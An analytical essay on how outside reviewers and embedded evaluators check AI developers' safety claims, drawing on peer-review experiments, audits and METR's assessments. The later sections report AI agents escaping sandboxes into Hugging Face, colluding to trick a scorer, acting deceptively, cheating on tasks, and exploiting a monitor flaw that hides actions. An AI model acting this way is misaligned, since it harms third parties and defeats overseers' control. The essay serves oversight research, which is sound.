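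Other developers have not shown the same readiness to submit their own written arguments. When the pilot appeared, Bowman and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had prepared such a complete case. In its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, said it hoped other companies would adopt risk reports, but noted that these reports still rely largely on what a company chooses to disclose about itself.

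Outside review only partly reduces dependence on the developer. METR acknowledged this in 2025 when it distinguished its review of Anthropic's report from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case for or against a model's safety. In a review, the developer chooses which dangers to discuss, selects the evidence and sets out the argument, and the reviewer looks for weaknesses in it. A good reviewer will notice some omissions, as METR did when it objected that AI could speed up research without fully automating it, but the developer's framing still determines where most of the reviewer's effort goes.

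In the other kind of exercise, the outsider writes the argument and the developers supply information for it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all participated in one such assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which METR designed and wrote to assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing from any of the companies that was important to its conclusions.

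## How many errors reviewers catch and how far their verdict can be trusted

METR found real mistakes in Anthropic's risk reports, but nobody can say how many it missed, because nobody has a full list of the mistakes. Researchers who study medical journals get round this problem by planting errors in a manuscript, sending it to reviewers and counting how many of those errors the reviewers report.

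### Planting errors in manuscripts

Two large experiments of this kind took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In the earlier one, described in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, reported in the editorial *Peer review* that the median reviewer spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

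The experiment tested two proposed improvements, hiding the authors' names from reviewers and asking reviewers to sign their reports. Reviewers in every group caught close to two errors on average, and Godlee and colleagues concluded that neither measure affected how many they caught.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training. They sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. On the later papers they found 2.71 and 3.0, and the training made little difference. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review.

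Reviewers in the two experiments therefore caught between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. The error they reported most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were particularly poor at noticing errors about the context of a study. Reviewers who did not recommend rejecting a paper had found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

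A paper's conclusion can also affect how hard reviewers look for errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference, and rated the identical methods higher in the version with a positive finding. Someone who expects a model to be safe may be similarly lenient with a report that says it is.

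### Do these rates apply to safety reviews?

METR's reviewers worked under better conditions than the BMJ's. A journal reviewer usually reads a manuscript alone and sends in comments. METR's team had weeks for each report and could question the authors, which is how Anthropic's mistake about the chain of thought was discovered.

Specialist knowledge and structured tools probably help too. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* reports a randomised trial of 129 manuscripts in which adding a statistician to the review improved reporting. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) found that early-career researchers with some training and a tool called COBPeer detected inadequate reporting of clinical trials better than the journals' usual reviewers. Both results concern how completely authors report their work, which is easier to check than whether their reasoning holds. There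 is little evidence on catching planted errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, covers 22 randomised trials, only two of which used manuscripts written for the purpose with errors added.

Other differences make safety reviews harder. Clinical trials have settled methods, so the experimenters could plant errors that any trained reviewer should recognise, but there are far fewer agreed standards for arguing that an AI system is safe. The planted errors were also visible in the text, whereas METR could not have found the mistake in Anthropic's staff survey by reading the report more closely. Knowing that there are errors to find does not always help much either. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, a news summary, mentions a study in which 260 readers were told to look for discrepancies in one trial report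 and missed 95% of the 39 it contained.

Reviewers therefore probably catch more than 30% of the errors that a direct question would expose, but they may catch far less than 30% of the false premises that both they and the developer believe. A developer could measure the detection rate of its own reviewers by planting a few errors in a draft risk report, with the reviewers' agreement, and then publish how many they found.

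### What a larger panel adds

If each reviewer independently has a probability *p* of catching an error, *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 30%, three reviewers all miss a given error 34% of the time, and ten all miss it 3% of the time. In a report with nine serious errors, like the BMJ test papers, three reviewers would together miss about three on average.

The figures that make ten reviewers look almost good enough are probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that each reviewer's chance of finding it does not depend on what the others miss. Neither assumption is likely, because people who trained in the same field learn to look for the same flaws and not to question the same assumptions.

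Suppose half the errors in a report are of a familiar kind, and each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching any one of them. The other half rest on assumptions the reviewers share, so each reviewer has only a 5% chance of catching any one of those. The average is still 30%, so readers could not distinguish this case from the simple one if a planted-error experiment reported only the average. The table shows how much the two cases differ as the panel grows.

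| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if each has a 30% chance of detection | Errors missed if half have a 55% chance and half a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% |

In the second case, the ten reviewers catch nearly all the familiar errors but miss 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Adding similar reviewers would reduce the misses very slowly. One reviewer with different training, who had a 50% chance of catching each unfamiliar error, would catch more of them than ten more similar reviewers.

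There is some direct evidence that reviewers are worse at handling this sort of error. A preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress covered 45 BMJ reviewers and 12 articles. The researchers scored how well the review process dealt with errors in the studies themselves and with errors in the "mental model" behind them, meaning the authors' picture of how things work. The median score was 4.5 for study errors and 2 for mental-model errors. Twelve articles is a small sample, but the result is consistent with METR's reviews. An argument about whether a model has hidden goals depends heavily on a picture of how training shapes such goals, and most people qualified to review it learned that picture from the same papers.

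### Auditors whom polluters chose and paid

The reviewers discussed so far were honest but missed problems. A reviewer may also notice a problem and have a reason not to report it. The best evidence on this comes from factories in India.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the required measurements cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

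Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
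2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been close to the backchecks.

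The researchers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but in the backchecks, 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

Under the new arrangement, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water.

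The drop in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave mainly the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up. Similarly, an honest AI safety reviewer who cannot delay a release gives a developer much less reason to change anything.

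The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could collect the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Even with backchecks, they would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency unless they were randomly assigned to plants.

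Reviewers can be lenient without committing fraud. Many journals let authors suggest their own reviewers, which is about as close as academic publishing comes to a developer picking its evaluator. *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication* (Schroter, Tite and colleagues, 2006) compared reviewers suggested by authors with those chosen by editors, using 788 reviews of 329 manuscripts at ten medical journals. Raters who did not know who had suggested each reviewer judged the two groups' reviews equally good. But the reviewers suggested by authors recommended acceptance more often (57% of the time, against 46% for those chosen by editors) and rejection less often (13% against 24%).

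Schroter, Tite and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was an innocent one, that authors suggest experts in their own field, who see why the work matters. For safety reviews, the result implies that letting a developer choose its reviewer may do little harm to error correction. It does more harm to the review's credibility with outsiders, because the chosen reviewer gives equally good criticism but a kinder verdict, and the verdict is the part most outsiders hear.

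### Certifiers who choose how much to disclose

A certifier that never lies can still tell the public very little, and may earn more by doing so. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, analysed a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers do not, and a certifier can find it out for a fee. The certifier announces the fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and sellers then decide whether to pay. Lizzeri showed that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

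Suppose, for example, that goods are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. If the certifier publishes the exact value, only sellers with good products gain by paying for a certificate. The certifier earns the most by charging $25, at which price the better half of the sellers buy. That brings in an average of $12.50 for every seller in the market.

Now suppose the certifier gives every paying seller the same certificate. If everyone pays, buyers value a certified product at the average, $50, and assume a product without a certificate is worthless. The certifier can then charge almost $50, and every seller will pay, including those with excellent products, who get nothing without a certificate. The certifier earns four times as much, and buyers learn nothing. If some products were harmful, the certifier would have to exclude them because they would lower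 the average, which is where the minimal standard comes from.

Secrecy can be much harder to maintain when no certifier controls disclosure. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best seller will do so. The next best then has to do the same to avoid looking average, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this the unravelling argument, which Asseyer and Weksler trace to several papers published between 1978 and 1981. Lizzeri's certifier stops the unravelling by selling everyone the same certificate.

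Real certifiers often behave roughly as the model predicts. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on pass/fail labels, gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which certifies that products pass but usually keeps the exact test results confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label lists the appliance's energy use and expected cost.

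Vague certificates can discourage bribery. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But if producers can decide how much to invest in quality, the certifier has to reveal something to reward that investment. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that, in this situation, a certifier leads the seller to provide better quality than it would without one, though not as good as if buyers were fully informed.

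METR's reviews are too detailed to fit the model of a certifier maximising its fees. The model is more useful for forecasting what might happen if safety review became a business. Developers would pay well for a certificate that said only "reviewed and found acceptable", and a reviewer that wanted to be hired would have little reason to add details.

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Relying on this for AI safety would be risky, because the certifiers in his model can be vague but cannot lie. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms competed by offering cheap reports with the findings their clients wanted. Competition helps when someone can catch false reports, as the backchecks did.

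### How far an endorsement should change an outsider's mind

Bayes' rule tells an outsider how much to learn from a favourable review. Start with the odds that the argument is sound, then multiply them by the chance of an endorsement if it is sound, divided by the chance of an endorsement if it is not:

odds after = odds before × P(endorsement if sound) ÷ P(endorsement if unsound)

If a reviewer endorses 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, an endorsement triples the odds that an argument is sound. These rates are invented, but 30% is not a harsh assumption for reviewers who miss most errors. An outsider who first thought the argument as likely to be sound as not would move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An outsider who started at 10% would move only to 25%.

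Suppose the developer asks three such reviewers, who judge independently, and outsiders learn only that at least one of them endorsed the argument. If the argument is sound, this happens 99.9% of the time. If it is unsound, the chance that all three refuse is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one endorses it 66% of the time. The odds that the argument is sound therefore rise only to about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

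An outsider who does not know about the other two reviewers will still put the probability at 75%. With ten reviewers, the correct figure would be 51%, so the endorsement would be almost no evidence. This can happen even when every reviewer is unbiased and honest, if the developer does not disclose the reviews it did not like.

Publishing all three verdicts makes a large difference, as the next table shows for the same reviewers and even starting odds.

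| What outsiders learn | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| At least one of three reviewers endorsed it | 60% |
| All three endorsed it | 96% |
| Two endorsed it and one refused | 56% |
| One endorsed it and two refused | 6% |
| None endorsed it | Under 1% |

If outsiders are told only that "at least one" reviewer was satisfied, they can't tell whether they should be nearly certain that the argument is right or almost sure that it is wrong. If one of three reviewers refuses to endorse the argument, that refusal cancels most of the support the other two endorsements added.

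The 96% figure assumes that the reviewers are independent. If similar training made them always reach the same verdict, three endorsements would be no stronger evidence than one, and belief would stay at 75%. The figure for a real panel is somewhere between the two, and outsiders usually can't tell where.

### Testing the remedies

Random assignment prevents the developer from asking several people and presenting the most favourable answer. If someone else draws one reviewer by lot and the public sees the verdict, an endorsement is worth the full 75% again. Random assignment should also remove the leniency that Schroter, Tite and colleagues measured in reviewers that authors had picked. It doesn't make errors easier to find, because a reviewer drawn at random from one small profession shares most of its assumptions.

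Paying reviewers from a common pool only partly removes their incentive to be lenient if developers still choose them. Duflo and colleagues note that plants would still have shopped for a favourable auditor if a pool had paid the auditors but the plants had chosen them. Money may not even be the main pressure on those who review AI developers, because an organisation whose work depends on being invited back has a reason to be gentle even if it charges nothing.

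The backchecks in Gujarat are harder to copy. They work because two engineers who measure the same chimney in the same fortnight should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one is making things up. But honest reviewers can easily disagree about whether a model could hide its goals. A second team could still recheck the factual parts of a review, such as whether a summary of survey responses is accurate, and the first team would work more carefully if it knew this might happen.

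A duty to publish every review looks like the remedy that achieves the most for the least change. It replaces the first row of the table above with one of the others, without changing who reviews or who pays. The duty has to begin before the result is known. If a developer announces each reviewer at the start, or lets the reviewer do so, as Anthropic did with METR, outsiders will notice when a review fails to appear. The duty also has to cover the reasons as well as the verdict, or reviewers could satisfy it with a bare pass mark like the one Lizzeri's certifier sells.

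A duty to publish reviews would not stop a developer from choosing one very lenient reviewer and publishing everything that reviewer wrote. If the reviewer endorses 95% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to 54%. Outsiders would need to know the reviewer's record to see this, which is one more reason to publish unfavourable reviews. Assigning reviewers at random would stop the developer from choosing a lenient one, but the duty to publish would still be needed to stop it from withholding unfavourable reviews.

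Named dissent means that a panel member who disagrees with the panel's conclusion can say so publicly under their own name. Without it, a panel of three that splits two to one can issue a single favourable verdict, and outsiders may mistake 56% for 96%. The case for signed reviews has mostly been about fairness. Godlee's essay on open peer review reports that most commentators in one journal's debate favoured it on ethical grounds, arguing that it would make reviewers more accountable. Her own experiment gives no reason to think that signing helps reviewers find more errors, and signing may also make them more polite. At the BMJ, where authors knew who had reviewed them, the gap between author-suggested and editor-suggested reviewers was larger than at the other journals, though Schroter, Tite and colleagues warned that other features of the journal might explain this. Naming dissenters is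 safer if the developer has no say in whether they work again.

An endorsement from a reviewer known to be sceptical is stronger evidence, as long as the scepticism responds to the quality of the argument. A reviewer who endorses 60% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones raises belief that an argument is sound from 50% to 92%, compared with 75% for the first reviewer. But a refusal from the sceptical reviewer is weaker evidence, lowering belief to 30% rather than about 13%. A critic who refuses nearly everything is of little use. If a critic endorses 6% of sound arguments and 2% of unsound ones, the ratio is still 3, so an endorsement raises belief as much as the first reviewer's does, but it rarely comes.

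Sceptics may also improve error correction, which most of the other remedies don't address. Emerson's experiment suggests that reviewers find more errors in results they dislike. If so, a panel should include someone who would dislike a finding that the model is safe enough to release. That person is also more likely to question assumptions the rest of the panel shares.

### Few competent reviewers, and fewer whom developers trust

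Developers can reasonably reply that they cannot share their training methods with reviewers chosen at random. Very few people understand frontier AI models well enough to review a safety argument, and a developer has to be able to trust them with secrets that a competitor or a foreign government would pay for.

The need for trust is a good reason to vet reviewers, but not to let the developer choose a reviewer for each report. A developer could object to names on a proposed list, on grounds of security or conflicts of interest, and then accept whoever is drawn from the final list. The Gujarat researchers also drew from a restricted list. Only auditors with the regulator's certificate could take part, and 42 firms were active in the first year and 34 in the second.

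AI safety probably has fewer suitable organisations than that, and each needs time to learn how a particular developer works. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year. Longer assignments would save effort here too, but would let reviewers grow close to the people they review. With only three or four organisations on the list, choosing reviewers at random would matter less than requiring every review to be made public.

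The shortage of competent people is more serious for error correction, because a small group whose members all know each other tends to keep missing the same errors. Specialists from other fields can partly ease the shortage, since not every section of a safety argument requires expertise in AI. A specialist in survey methods could have raised METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey after reading the questionnaire and the responses, without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

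## Testing unreleased models and questioning staff under agreement

In Gujarat, engineers caught false audit reports by going to the plants and repeating the measurements. Outsiders can do something similar in AI safety if a developer lets them test an unreleased model, read internal records and question staff. This gives them their own evidence, which may contradict the developer's. Such access can expose false information like that in Anthropic's staff survey, which METR missed when it had only the text.

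The developer still decides what the outsiders may see, how long they may stay and, quite often, what they may publish.

### What each kind of access can test

The simplest kind of access, the ordinary customer interface, is enough to find out whether a model's safeguards work. In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, ran their first joint test of a model before its release, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they found that jailbreaks could make the model give answers its safeguards should have prevented. The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, also tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026. Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so most researchers could not check the company's claims about it independently.

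A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be unable to help or only unwilling. To find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, testers ask for a version without them. They also ask for the raw chain of thought, which developers often hide from customers or replace with a summary. When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided both, along with updated answers to an earlier questionnaire and a guide to setting up the software that lets the model work as a coding agent (METR, 2026).

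Outsiders can learn little from testing a model about how the developer trained it or who monitors it. They need internal documents, training records and conversations with staff to find that out. A few specialists also study model internals, the numbers the network computes as it runs, hoping to find information missing from the model's written output.

| Access | A claim it can test | What the tester still takes on trust |
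|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The safeguards block dangerous requests | What the model could do without them |
| Version without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | That the model is trying its best |
| Raw chain of thought | The model is not cheating or underperforming on purpose | That training has not taught it to leave things out |
| Internal documents and records | The developer has described its training and monitoring correctly | That the developer has supplied all the relevant records |
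| Private staff interviews | Employees believe what the company has stated | That the staff are not all mistaken |
| Model internals | The model's stated reasoning matches what happens inside it | That the methods for reading internals work |

Each kind of access partly makes up for the weakness of another. For example, someone who has read the training records can better judge how far to trust the chain of thought.

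### What the agreements settle

Nearly every tester signs a nondisclosure agreement. This does little harm by itself, because the tester can keep a training method secret and still publish a verdict. Publication review matters more, because it gives the developer a contractual right to read the tester's report before it appears and have confidential details removed. Some developers also require approval. OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR said so in a note at the top.

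Time matters because a tester with only two days can look only where the developer suggests. The Gujarat trial showed why payment matters too. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but *Featured Research*, a page listing its work, acknowledges that METR has accepted free access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's use. This creates less of a conflict of interest than a fee would, but the tester still depends on the developer's goodwill.

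Testers also need the right to report that a developer refused a request. Otherwise, the public cannot tell whether a tester looked for a problem and found none or was not allowed to look. In October 2026, METR proposed that developers permit private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

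### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. A model can make itself look safe by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, so METR had an AI system read through GPT-5's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but the same search found many cases of the model cheating on its tasks. An outsider could not have learned either of these things from the model's final answers alone.

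Training might have made the model's reasoning misleading, and METR could not find out by reading more of it, so METR also asked OpenAI to complete an assurance checklist. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and the search results were not misleading. The evaluation combined METR's own evidence with assurances that METR could not verify.

OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed on LessWrong what METR had taken out:

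- further details about the assurance checklist, including specific wording
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato wrote that none of these cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a document that METR had not intended as robust formal oversight.

His list is useful because it lets outsiders judge whether the missing material could matter. The cuts to the checklist probably matter most, because one loose word in an answer can mislead, as "negligible" later did in Anthropic's answer. Readers of the GPT-5 report could not see all of OpenAI's wording, so they had to trust that METR had noticed anything evasive.

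### Four developers in one assessment

For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought. The companies also provided non-public information, including how they used these models internally and controlled them. The arrangements were complicated enough that METR needed a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), to help structure the project and negotiate the agreements.

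METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which of their non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's summary, *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In a private report, METR can tell a company's engineers exactly what went wrong and where, which helps them correct errors. The public version has to leave some of that out. Readers who trust METR's judgement can learn whether the omissions matter from its statement about redactions at the front of the report.

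The assessment concerned AI agents that might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that built them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing. METR also found that on hard tasks agents often broke their constraints and acted deceptively, and that their judgement was significantly worse than that of human experts.

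None of the four companies had an obvious interest in publishing this conclusion, which is some evidence that their control over the evidence did not extend to the verdict. However, "plausibly" and "minimal" are cautious words, and the assessment describes the companies as they were in February and March 2026. Outsiders also can't tell how much useful evidence a company declined to release, only that METR thought the remaining text supported its conclusions.

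### Access after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when some of them broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

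METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the dates and added one of the questions, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

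A day before reaching this agreement, METR published a proposal for such investigations. The Decoder reported that METR wanted outsiders to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was of the narrower kind.

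The questions METR had not been asked to examine included whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### How longer access improved the findings

METR originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These transcripts were a reasonable place to start but a poor basis for general statements, because the search could easily have missed an agent that used the message board but never touched Hugging Face.

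The investigators described this limitation in a draft, and OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which covered agents that had interacted with the main message board. METR expanded and revised its account considerably as a result. The investigators also corrected a basic error. Until the third visit, they had thought that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent.

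METR also checked whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The method is worth copying because a developer that wanted to hide an agent would have to remove it from both sets of records. A determined developer could still do that if it supplied both sets, as OpenAI did here.

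The investigators still could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that its agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and on at least one occasion failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. METR caught several of their mistakes, expected that there were others, and could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose. OpenAI gave METR free use of the model,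 which METR estimated was worth about $400,000.

Using another developer's model to read the records would have been safer, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its secrets to a competitor. As AI systems' records grow longer, many testers will face the same choice.

### What METR could publish about the breach

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private report included more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the rest. The two organisations tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. METR again stated at the front of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

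OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It admitted that this had influenced some of its judgement calls on drafting and redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims.

That admission makes the report's tone less useful as evidence, but it affects the value of the numbers much less. Readers deciding how alarmed to be should allow for some restraint in METR's measured language.

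The outside account also gives limited support to OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. METR's transcripts support this, since about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. But METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking it.

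### A private report and a public summary

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to a separate pilot at OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but that OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and the devices it lent them never left the premises.

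They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a full 61-page report. It later told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The public had to wait until 22 October for a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. The pilot worked well for correcting errors, because two people found serious flaws in three weeks and OpenAI acted on them. It did much less for outside credibility, because readers of the summary learn that the monitoring system had flaws but have only OpenAI's word that it no longer does.

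A second visit to test the patches would have helped without revealing anything to competitors. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### From visits to standing access

Visits like these start after a developer has finished a model or discovered a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which a tester cannot observe by prompting the model. Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports it.

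An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, each committed their companies to having embedded evaluators. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

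Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share a design when there is a strong enough reason.

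Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text. This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, when the company could veto the whole document.

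The team has to keep its work secret from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's confidential information, but fewer people at METR can then catch the team's mistakes.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier. A reader who hears that "independent evaluators" have examined a model needs to know their tier, because a first-tier evaluator's silence may mean only that Anthropic did not approve the report.

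**OpenAI.** On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of assessments. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

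Apollo disclosed its terms in some detail, and the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will list the questions they could not assess. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

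The rule is stricter for information from employees, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This sensibly keeps office rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence most likely to contradict its official account. Apollo can partly address this by reporting when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explaining how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

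| Engagement | What the developer could do before publication | What the tester could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Review the report | METR later listed the kinds of material it had cut |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Approve the use of non-public evidence | Whether the missing material was important |
| METR on the Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | Remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Cuts described in agreed wording, plus a statement on their importance |
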